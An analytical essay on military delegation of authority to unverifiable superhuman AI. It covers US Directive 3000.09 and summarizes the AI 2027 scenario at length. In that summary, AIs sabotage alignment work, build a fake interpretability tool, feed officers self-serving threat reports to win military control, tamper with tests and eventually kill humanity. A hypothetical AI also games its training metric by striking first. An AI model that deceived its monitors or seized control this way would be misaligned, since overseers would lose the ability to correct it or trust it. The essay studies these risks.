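# Would Militaries Give Operational Authority to Superhuman AI They Cannot Verify?

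## What it means to give an AI operational authority

Operational authority is the power to decide how armed forces fight an operation, including what they attack, when, and with which weapons. That power passes down a chain of people, from a president or minister through commanders to the crew at a launcher. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". Under that definition, a machine cannot be a link in the chain, but a commander can still delegate to one. Delegation means that the system acts on its own decisions within limits a person has stated, and nobody approves each act.

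Armed forces have delegated to simple machines for decades. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The newer prospect is delegation to a superhuman AI, meaning a system better than the best human experts at its task, when nobody can confirm that it works or that it shares its users' aims. Some forecasts, of which the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* is the best known, have governments doing this within months. Many premises of such forecasts remain "hotly contested", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Even if the premises about technology are right, what armed forces would do with it depends a great deal on how much authority is at stake.

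### A ladder of authority

An imaginary regional command defends a stretch of coast. It has radars, batteries of interceptor missiles, two fighter squadrons, and long-range missiles that can reach launch sites and airfields across the water. An AI helps manage all of this, and the command can give it any of five roles.

| Rung | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Flags a radar track as a probable cruise missile; ranks enemy launchers by threat | Work out the response themselves |
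| Approval | Proposes a specific act, such as two interceptors from the northern battery at that track | Approve or reject each proposal |
| Veto | Launches unless somebody stops it | Watch, and step in if they see a mistake |
| Limits | Fires without asking, from midnight to six, inside a box over the sea, at missiles and drones only | Set the time, area and target types beforehand |
| Campaign | Decides over weeks where batteries, aircraft and missiles go and what to hold back | Set the aims |

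Military writers usually describe these arrangements by the human's position relative to a decision "loop". A human in the loop approves each action (this covers approval and, loosely, advice). A human on the loop supervises and can stop the system (veto). A human out of the loop does neither, like the command's officers once the AI is firing within limits. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cautions that these are not agreed legal classes. The real degree of control depends on design, deployment, and whether an operator has time to intervene.

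Decision support is software that finds, ranks or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. It includes both AI that advises an officer and AI that proposes a decision for the officer to approve. An officer who receives advice still has to work out a decision, while one who receives a proposal only has to judge it, and may have very little time to do so. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives a strike recommendation from an ally's model with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal officer. The commander authorises the strike and it goes ahead without problems, but no published Australian doctrine had settled how the law applied to that kind of recommendation.

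Approval can mean much more than this. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under Pentagon rules in force since September 2026, AI-written code counts as unverified input, and a human must review and approve any AI-made change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. A developer can run the code and look at it again the next day, whereas the commander at 0247 cannot test the strike before approving it.

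Moving from approval to veto changes what happens when the officer does not respond, even if the software stays the same. Suppose thirty missiles will reach the coast in four minutes. If the officer must approve each shot, nobody shoots at the missiles whose proposals she fails to reach in time. If she has only a veto, the system launches on any mistaken proposal she does not catch in time. The veto is therefore about as reliable as the human oversight behind it, and that oversight is not guaranteed. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed ten officials who were building ten military AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Such monitoring is slower than an officer ready to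 abort a launch, but it is how a command would learn that the officer had stopped catching errors.

On the limits rung, the AI and the launchers it controls become what US policy calls an autonomous weapon system, meaning one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. People still make a choice, but they make it earlier and in terms that can be too general to settle the specific target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Outlook India, relaying a *New York Times* investigation, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and that its software then selected the specific target, which investigators believe was a group of propane tanks. Even careful limits can leave it unclear what they cover. Just Security gives the case of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against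 a particular formation of tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the original order covers hunting each of them, and whether the commander is liable if the hunt goes wrong.

Terms like "in the loop" describe individual engagements, so they mostly don't describe who holds authority on the campaign rung. Suppose the AI has moved two batteries south, leaving the port exposed, and has assigned tonight's strike missiles to bridges rather than airfields. An officer could still approve every launch by hand, which would put her in the loop while the AI ran the campaign. Official categories have the same gap. Scale AI, a US company, uses "agentic warfare" for AI systems that would "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". Just Security finds it unclear where such systems would fall in the Pentagon's definitions,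 which apply to weapons.

How much authority a system has depends on permission as well as engineering. Anduril, a US weapons company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and according to Just Security, the drone can carry out the whole mission cycle alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. So a military may not need a new weapon to move from human approval to a human veto, or from a veto to human-set limits. An order and a changed setting could be enough, which affects how fast a handover could happen.

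### Two ways to fail

Reliability is how often a system does what its designers built it to do, under the conditions in which people use it. The White House defines it as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Alignment is whether the system pursues the aims of its principals, the people it is supposed to serve, as they intend them, even when none of them is watching.

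Suppose the enemy jams the regional command's coastal radars, and the AI, working from degraded returns, classifies a friendly patrol aircraft as a cruise missile and shoots it down. This is a reliability failure, because the AI was defending the coast, as everyone wanted, but did it badly. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists causes of this sort: malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, and enemy cyber attacks. People can measure how often such failures happen. If the AI handles 2,000 tracks a day and classifies 99.9% of them correctly, it gets about two wrong every day, and the commander can decide whether that error rate is acceptable.

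An alignment failure might begin with an AI that was trained on simulated battles and scored on how few enemy missiles got through. Destroying launchers before they fire would improve that score. Given authority over the strike missiles, the AI destroys launchers across the water during a tense week without fighting, and starts the war that the command was there to deter. Every sensor works and every missile hits its target, so a better radar or a more accurate classifier would only make the attack more effective.

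Current civilian systems show milder forms of both problems. On reliability, UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* describes a benchmark of office and household chores. Researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions, and the best scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. On alignment, the blogger thezvi complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that a later version solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at whatever an AI grader will score highly. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the same pattern as the AI that learned to keep its score low by shooting first.

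US policy has more developed terms for reliability than for alignment. The White House memorandum defines reliability, robustness (holding up outside intended conditions), controllability (the ability to monitor and correct a system) and steerability (the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives). Steerability is the closest of these to alignment, but it describes what makers can do to a system, and they may skilfully steer it towards a misstated objective.

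### What "cannot verify" can mean

Verifying a system means gathering evidence good enough to justify confidence in its reliability and alignment before anyone relies on it. A ministry that says it cannot verify an AI may be in any of several situations, which call for different remedies.

A range crew can test a weapon by firing at target drones and counting the hits, but there may be no test for an AI's campaign plan, because nobody can fight the same war a hundred times to learn whether the plan was good. AI research has a similar problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the point that training works best where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Even when a test exists, its results can become outdated. Homeland Security News Wire's *When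 Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes static systems, which developers can measure against known scenarios before deployment, from systems that keep learning in the field, whose certification may no longer hold once they meet conditions that the testers never tried.

In other cases, a test exists but the military has no time to run it. Waiting would solve this problem, but it would not help where no test exists. The White House wants the most advanced models in the hands of national security staff "without delay", and companies replace those models often. The article on The Cove notes that scholars have not settled whether a decision-support system needs a new legal review each time its maker updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model.

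The testers may also be unable to follow the system's reasoning. If the regional AI is better than any staff officer and leaves the port undefended, even the best analysts may be unable to tell whether the move is a sacrifice that will win the month's fighting, an error, or a step towards something its principals never asked for. This problem is specific to superhuman systems, and it grows with the superiority that makes them worth using.

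Sometimes the obstacle is that another party holds the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was about research speed, not weapons. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside readers got the conclusions without most of the support for them. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A defence ministry could bargain for better access than the public gets, but it would still have to interpret what it saw.

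### The people who have to agree

A handover needs the consent, or at least the acquiescence, of several people who answer for different things.

The tester is responsible for showing that the system did what the test record says, under the conditions recorded there. Testing and its oversight are sometimes thinly staffed. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon division that helps teach the department's responsible-AI guidelines could hire ten people and had filled three of those posts by February 2026.

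The lawyer answers for legality at two stages. Before forces use a weapon, a weapons review determines whether they can do so lawfully, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of the treaty's parties. During operations, a legal officer advises on particular strikes, sometimes in thirty seconds.

The commander answers for what her forces do, including under the law of command responsibility. A writer on The Cove complains most sharply that the commander must answer for recommendations that she neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit. The writer also reminds officers that they can refuse.

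The minister or president is accountable for the war and for the rules everyone else works under. President Trump used the memorandum to order an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, which no tester or colonel could have done. A political leader can overrule or replace the others, but they can make that politically damaging, above all by putting an objection in writing.

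Each rung changes which of these people must agree, and to what. A headquarters can adopt an advisory tool much as it adopts other software, and armed forces already have. According to Homeland Security News Wire, AI-assisted systems helped US forces strike what Central Command claimed were more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The record is more mixed on the limits rung. According to Just Security, the natural reading of US policy is that the Pentagon does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the department has never said so directly. Authority over a campaign would require a political leader to accept a system whose mistakes might not show until weeks later, after the port has fallen. Whether militaries would grant authority therefore has to be asked separately for each rung, and a yes on one is only weak evidence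 about the next.

An AI that outplans the best general staff is still a forecast, but AI that its users cannot fully check is already in use at lower levels of authority. An OpenAI researcher quoted by thezvi claims that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that on METR's updated tests recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do worse than people on work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents succeed unaided on 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adjusts the company's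 data and finds 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. None of these figures comes from tests of military command.

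## How AI 2027 and similar scenarios have the military hand over control

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a fictional account of the years to 2030. An American company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly capable AIs while a Chinese company, DeepCent, tries to catch up. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, the US military deploys an AI that secretly has its own aims, and nearly everyone is dead by the middle of 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control of AI.

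The AI Futures Project presents AI 2027 as a prediction, not a recommendation. In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that they hope it does not happen. The group was also less sure of the dates than the month-by-month story suggests. It considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but its members' median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the last stretch, from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that beats all humans at everything, could go up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

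AI 2027 drew on feedback from over 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies and talk through their moves. It credits the exercises with forcing its writers to be concrete and giving them a better sense of the strategic landscape. It does not report how often players put an AI in charge of a military, so the exercises are only weak evidence that real officers would do it.

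### The race ending

In AI 2027, the Pentagon hires OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the integration. In February 2027 officials see Agent-2, which is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans but can run as thousands of copies at once. Chinese spies steal it the same month, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

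By August, AIs dominate AI research. The President worries that they may not be entirely on America's side, and that it may not be completely safe to build them into command-and-control networks, through which commanders receive information and send orders. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient. According to a note by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the military has so far tried only older models, for data analysis and surveillance.

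OpenBrain cannot give that assurance. Its staff train each model to follow a written set of goals and rules, but they cannot check whether the training worked. A model that behaves well in tests may be following the rules only for now, because this serves some other goal. Officials plan for an AI that goes rogue and agree on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres, but they consider the danger unlikely, and far fewer people work on it than on the plans for keeping ahead of China.

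In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-3, the older model that monitors it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, which could mean Agent-4 had been sabotaging the work. Probes that look for deceptive thoughts inside the model also keep raising alarms. Neither finding is conclusive, since the probes are known for false alarms, and DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain's human alignment researchers explain their concerns in a memo, which a whistleblower leaks. In response, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which hears both sides and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company.

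That vote transfers no military authority, but it puts the burden of proof on the researchers who want to stop. Unless they can show that Agent-4 is misaligned, work continues without evidence that it is aligned. Military testing, by contrast, is supposed to produce evidence before a system is used. The vote is also close enough that two members changing their minds would have reversed the result.

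OpenBrain then applies some quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. In November the committee grants Agent-5 more autonomy, hoping for untraceable cyberattacks and a decisive win over China. China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he shouldn't stop while winning, and he agrees.

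By December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours every day. Copies on extra-secure computers handle classified material. So far Agent-5 only gives advice, which is the lowest level of authority, but this changes who has influence. Some officials refuse to use it, and Kokotajlo and Lifland note that rivals who do use it outcompete them. The scenario therefore works even if some officers distrust the system, as long as the officers who trust it do better than those who don't.

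In AI 2027, the handover comes in 2028. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can create weapons to resist all of this. Senior officers put aside "their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop" and speed up Agent-5's deployment across the military and the arms industry. In Beijing, Chinese AIs make the same argument.

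The main text covers this in a few sentences. A note lists what the deployment might include: undersea drones, perhaps a few thousand, that tail enemy nuclear submarines and stand ready to attack them all at once, and small attack drones that need no radio link to an operator. Agent-5 also takes on intelligence analysis, espionage, and command and control, where "in every wargame and simulation" it proves to be by far the best strategist the US has.

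These uses give AI different levels of authority. A drone that attacks without a signal acts within limits that somebody set before launch, whereas a system that serves as the country's chief strategist may be running the campaign. AI 2027 lists them together as parts of a single rollout, but a defence ministry would decide on each separately. It is also unclear how much formal authority Agent-5 ever receives. In mid-2028 it still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

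To arm themselves faster, both countries create special economic zones, where AI plans production and governments waive red tape. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month. Most of the new capacity goes into building more factories, with the rest divided between weapons and consumer goods. AI 2027 bases this on the conversion of car plants to war production in the Second World War, which it assumes superintelligent managers could do about five times faster. As support, it cites a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a datacentre in about a tenth of the usual time, though it expresses strong scepticism about the claim.

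At the end of 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but it holds back because humans still have the advantage in physical force, including nuclear weapons, and could probably shut it down. Military deployment and the robot economy remove that advantage. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace in which both are replaced by a joint successor that shares their distorted aims. In 2030, the successor releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill most of the survivors.

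### What the officers have to believe

AI 2027 relies on four premises to get from the President's doubts to the officers' consent. One is that superior performance in simulation qualifies an AI for command. Agent-5 has no war record, so the military has to judge it by its results in wargames and simulations. How well those results predict performance in war is a question about testing. Even if they predicted it perfectly, they would show only that Agent-5 wins, not what it will do with the forces once it controls them, which is a question about alignment.

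The officers also learn about the threat from the system that stands to gain from it. In the earlier coastal command example, this would be like the AI reporting new launchers across the water and then advising that only an AI with full control of the missiles could cope with them. A commander would normally check such a report against satellites, intercepted messages and human agents, but in the scenario Agent-5 can take over the analysis of those sources too. Its warning could even be true. By 2029 both countries are heavily armed with new weapons because both militaries acted on the same advice.

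The evidence that Agent-5 is safe comes largely from AIs too. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe Agent-5 building a fake interpretability tool (a tool for reading what goes on inside a model). The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are benign. Agent-2, which is three generations older, does most of the monitoring because OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more to run a less capable AI. One piece of safety evidence is sound. Before releasing Agent-5 to the public, OpenBrain relies on a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use) showing that Agent-5 always refuses malicious requests. But it doesn't show whether Agent-5 serves its own principals, so an honest tester could approve Agent-5 and miss the danger.

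The remaining premise is that rules quickly stop constraining the military. Procurement rules slow the Pentagon down in 2026 but no longer appear to by 2028. The handover passage mentions no tester, weapons review or legal adviser, and the officers overcome a feeling rather than a regulation. The notes explain that Congress and the courts fail to stop OpenBrain early in 2027 because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. They don't explain what happened to the military's own procedures. A president can change some of those procedures fast, as Trump's order to update the autonomous weapons directive within 90 days suggests. Even so, the scenario argues for this premise the least, and existing institutions offer more evidence on it than on the others.

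Agent-5 produces the threat report, the promised remedy and much of the safety evidence. A single intelligence service or testing body that did not rely on Agent-5 might catch a lie in any of these, which could undermine much of the case for handing over control. The handover depends on such bodies being missing, outmatched or ignored. In the scenario, the company ignores a pile of urgent memos from its own alignment team.

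### The military in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. It then builds a new series of models called Safer, the first of which reason in English people can read.

The US military relies on AI in this version too. In February 2028 the President, with superhuman advice available, chooses to race China. Special economic zones follow, and the Pentagon gets priority on the new robots, many of which are drones and missiles. The arms race pushes both governments to hand "increasing trust to their AIs", until the two countries agree a treaty in July. The two endings differ in whether the American AI turns out to be aligned. AIs also write most of the safety case and tests for Safer-4, the superintelligent model. If its makers have got something wrong, they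 will have no way of knowing until it is too late.

In AI 2027, China's leaders do not fully trust their AIs at first. By June 2028, the AIs are part of the military and advise the government, and they have had time to prove useful and produce a great deal of evidence that they can be trusted. That evidence is wrong about the newest model, DeepCent-2. US diplomats propose a set of tests, the Chinese have older models run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The diplomats then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the datacentres where the tests ran, implying that it could have tampered with them, but the discussion makes no progress.

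*AI 2027* does not recommend its slowdown ending either. The AI Futures Project wrote that ending second, as the most likely way for people to stay in control, after finding the race ending most plausible. It published its recommendation in 2026 as *AI 2040*, in which American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year, which would give testers and lawyers time they never get in the race ending. Axios also reports that Vice President Vance, who is near the top of the real chain of command, has read *AI 2027*.

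### Other scenarios

The motive for a handover is clearest in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024). He argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage. According to Lawfare, he thinks this advantage would determine whether the US or China dominates the world. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that superintelligence "will be the United States' most important national defense project".

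Aschenbrenner also writes that nobody yet knows how to reliably control AI systems much smarter than people, and that failure could easily be catastrophic. A government that accepted both claims would face exactly the choice in *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner considers the control problem solvable, but Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the essay's plan for a government takeover of the leading AI companies assumes that AI stays controllable, an assumption that research on deceptive AI behaviour has since weakened. Dubach also finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, whose decisions are harder to predict. This is one commentator's judgment, but it is relevant because a general staff deciding whether to trust a machine would be more like a political coalition in this respect.

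In a scenario Zweibelson wrote for Marine Corps University Press, China announces human-level AI in 2027 after stealing and reverse-engineering American work. Washington uses emergency powers to seize OpenAI and similar systems. Some companies sue, but the Supreme Court sides with the government because of the threat to civilisation. Exceptional technological advances follow from 2028 to 2030, as the government directs the seized systems at national problems such as healthcare and economic development. As in *AI 2027*, rivalry with China overrides normal limits on the state, though here after a court case. However, government ownership of a powerful AI does not by itself give that AI command authority.

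Slow adoption would give people more chances to refuse. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, describes five futures. In one, capable AI spreads gradually because each deployment needs customisation, security reviews and staff training. The coastal command would have to connect the AI to radars and launchers of different ages, clear it for classified networks and retrain every crew. Somebody could object at each of these steps, before the AI controls any missiles. But CFG also warns that geopolitical rivalry encourages shortcuts around safeguards, so adoption might not stay slow in a crisis.

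The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* treats how much autonomy people grant AI as an open question, separate from how capable AI becomes. This separation seems right for armed forces too. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, authority follows capability within a few months, which is a forecast about institutions more than about technology.

### Would real officers behave this way?

Jon Lindsay, a critic who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, addresses the military side directly. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Lindsay (2025) calls *AI 2027* speculative science fiction. He argues that its extrapolations look precise but rest on dubious assumptions, and that defence contractors and acquisition offices profit from talk of a race that China might win. He defines artificial general intelligence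 as a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, and puts the chance of it arriving by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero.

On the military side, he argues that technology cannot automate the whole decision cycle. Sensors can observe, weapons can act and AI can fill in missing data, but humans must still supply the judgment that guides them all, including goals and values. The passage he quotes from *AI 2027* describes officials' fears in August 2027, not the 2028 handover, so he does not say at what point he thinks real officers would balk.

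Lindsay's argument is weaker when applied to the handover than it first looks. He accepts that AI will outperform people at many specific tasks, and beating the staff at air defence or campaign planning would be enough to tempt a commander. If machines cannot supply judgment, a handover would go badly, but someone might still attempt one. Lindsay lists overoptimism about automation, and officers who depend too much on AI, among the real dangers. He also complains that slick presentations corrupt national security decisions, and in AI 2027, Agent-5 wins over the Oversight Committee partly with very polished prototypes and visualisations. He disagrees sharply with AI 2027 about whether a system like Agent-5 will exist, but much less about whether officials might trust one too much.

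*AI 2027*, published seven months before Lindsay's essay, already addresses the suspicion that its plot depends on magical persuasion. It deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because it tells people what many of them already believe and the officials have plenty of other worries. The officers' trust can also grow in small steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that people at first refuse to let AI agents buy things unsupervised, then allow small purchases as the agents build up trust.

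That is a believable account of shoppers. It also fits an officer who lets an AI intercept drones over empty sea, since she will know by morning whether it worked, but it fits a campaign less well because a bad decision may stay hidden for weeks. The authors also report, from personal conversations, that most people at the leading AI companies don't expect to need any slowdown. But those people are selling the system, while the officers who would have to rely on it would be held responsible for any deaths if it failed. The scenario contains very little about how officers weigh that responsibility.

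A participant in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post and discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the smaller objection that the scenario puts too much emphasis on humanoid robots, since the world already has billions of "human-shaped things". If that is right, an AI could direct a war through ordinary soldiers long before any factory made a million robots a month. Soldiers could refuse an order that a robot army might carry out, but they would have to know that something was wrong with it.

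## What US policy requires before a machine may use force

In *AI 2027*, the officers who hand American forces to Agent-5 have only their own discomfort to overcome. Real officers would also have a rulebook, and the part of it closest to this decision is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It covers how the department designs, buys, tests and uses weapons with autonomous functions, and it binds everyone from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to commanders in the field. (Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, which is why newer statements mention a "War Department".)

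In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, and no new edition had appeared by the end of the month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), a Russian-language summary of *Washington Post* reporting. The 2023 text therefore still seems to be in force, and it is more permissive than officials make it sound.

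### Human judgment, but not a human in the loop

The directive's central standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a separate judgment for each shot. An officer at the coastal command who authorizes the AI at midnight to fire within limits until six has made a judgment about the use of force before any shot is fired. The department has to decide whether that judgment is enough for that weapon in that place.

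The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system also suggests that a human need not approve every engagement. Under the 2023 edition, such a weapon acts "without further intervention by an operator", and an operator is defined as a person. The directive sets out how these weapons can be approved. If a human had to approve every engagement, none could qualify, and most of the approval procedure would have no purpose.

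The directive limits what the weapon may do after activation. The weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Operators must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and they need controls they can understand, including a clear way to switch functions off.

The directive also does not ban any class of weapon. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for it, said so when the new edition came out and called the revision "not a major policy change". The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, but experts told Breaking Defense that the revision added a flow chart and a working group, with no major new limits. Reviewers can still reject an individual weapon, in which case the flow chart ends with an instruction not to develop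 or field it.

Officials sometimes make the policy sound stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites Directive 3000.09 for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive. The official may have been describing what the forces do in practice, and that description could well be true. But a practice is easier to change than a rule, because changing it doesn't require a signed document.

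### What the testers have to show

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must undergo testing. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limited. The directive sets no pass mark, but it explains that minimising failure means cutting unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than eliminating risk by never firing. The responsible officials could therefore judge two misclassified radar tracks a day acceptable.

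The directive on autonomy in weapon systems sets testing requirements suited to AI, which an official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) expected to play a growing role in these systems. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system on new data, and test later software changes. NOTUS's report that the directive does not cover specific testing for AI is therefore too strong.

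Other requirements suit simpler machines. After a software change, testers are supposed to identify each new "operating state", a set of values describing the system's condition, and examine how the weapon behaves in it. Testers can do this for a launcher with modes such as standby, tracking and firing, but nobody knows how to list the operating states of a large neural network. The directive also calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. An AI whose plans even the best analysts could not understand would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

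The directive has no term for alignment, and its list of causes of failure does not include a system that pursues its own aims. But if the coastal AI destroyed launchers across the water on its own initiative, the directive would still count this as an "unintended engagement", meaning force against targets that commanders did not intend to attack. On a plain reading, then, a weapon that nobody can verify should not pass, whether the worry is reliability or alignment. A separate and harder problem is how testers could ever gain enough confidence in a system cleverer than they are.

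### Three signatures, twice

Unless a weapon falls into an exempt category, three senior officials must all approve it before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The first three are the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's second-ranking military officer). For the second approval, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

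Before development, these officials mostly check designs and plans. The design has to leave room for human judgment and account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The program must also have a testing plan and a completed preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the officials check the results of tests under realistic enemy action, along with operator training, a full legal review, and monitoring to catch changes in how or where forces use the weapon. A working group with representatives from the test office and the General Counsel supports them, but neither the chief tester nor the chief lawyer is among those who decide.

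An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. For AI, this requirement could matter more than the original review. If the coastal command's supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, someone must decide each time whether the change is substantial, and the directive gives no test for this. The working group can advise, but only when a service or agency asks.

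The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of the Vice Chairman or any of the three under secretaries. Testing, legal review and the human-judgment standard still apply, but no senior panel checks that anybody has met them. The directive doesn't define urgent need or put a time limit on the waiver. The reports in *AI 2027* that China is preparing a nuclear first strike would surely count as urgent, so two officials could bypass the panel.

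Outsiders cannot tell how strict the process is in practice, or even whether the review panel has ever refused a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### The coastal command's AI, rung by rung

If the coastal command's AI only ranks enemy launchers for an officer to consider, it probably falls outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems.

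If the AI proposes interceptions and an officer approves each one, the AI and its launchers make up a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. These weapons need no senior review. The machine can find, track, identify and rank targets and choose when to fire, as long as the operator controls the choice of individual targets or "specific target groups". A group must be a particular one, such as one formation of tanks, rather than a whole class like "enemy tanks". However, the directive sets no minimum time for the operator's decision, so approving the AI's proposal within thirty seconds counts the same as approving it after an hour of study.

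If the command gives the officer only a veto, the AI and its launchers become an autonomous weapon, but they may still avoid senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend staffed bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. Defending an air base against thirty incoming missiles fits this exemption well. Firing long-range missiles at launch sites across the water does not, so the same AI under the same officer would have to pass senior review before it could do that.

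It is unclear whether an AI that fires unattended from midnight to six would count as "operator-supervised" under the directive. The term applies to systems designed to let operators step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. An AI with a working stop button and nobody sitting beside it might fit that wording, but it would hardly fit the purpose. A sceptical reviewer could also doubt that any operator would catch a wrong launch in time when thirty missiles are four minutes away.

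The directive seems designed to address the possibility that a changed setting could let a weapon fire unless a human vetoes it, instead of only after a human approves. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes must go through senior review unless an exemption covers it. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon outside the exempt uses. An officer who let the AI fire the strike missiles by itself would break department policy, even if the software allowed it.

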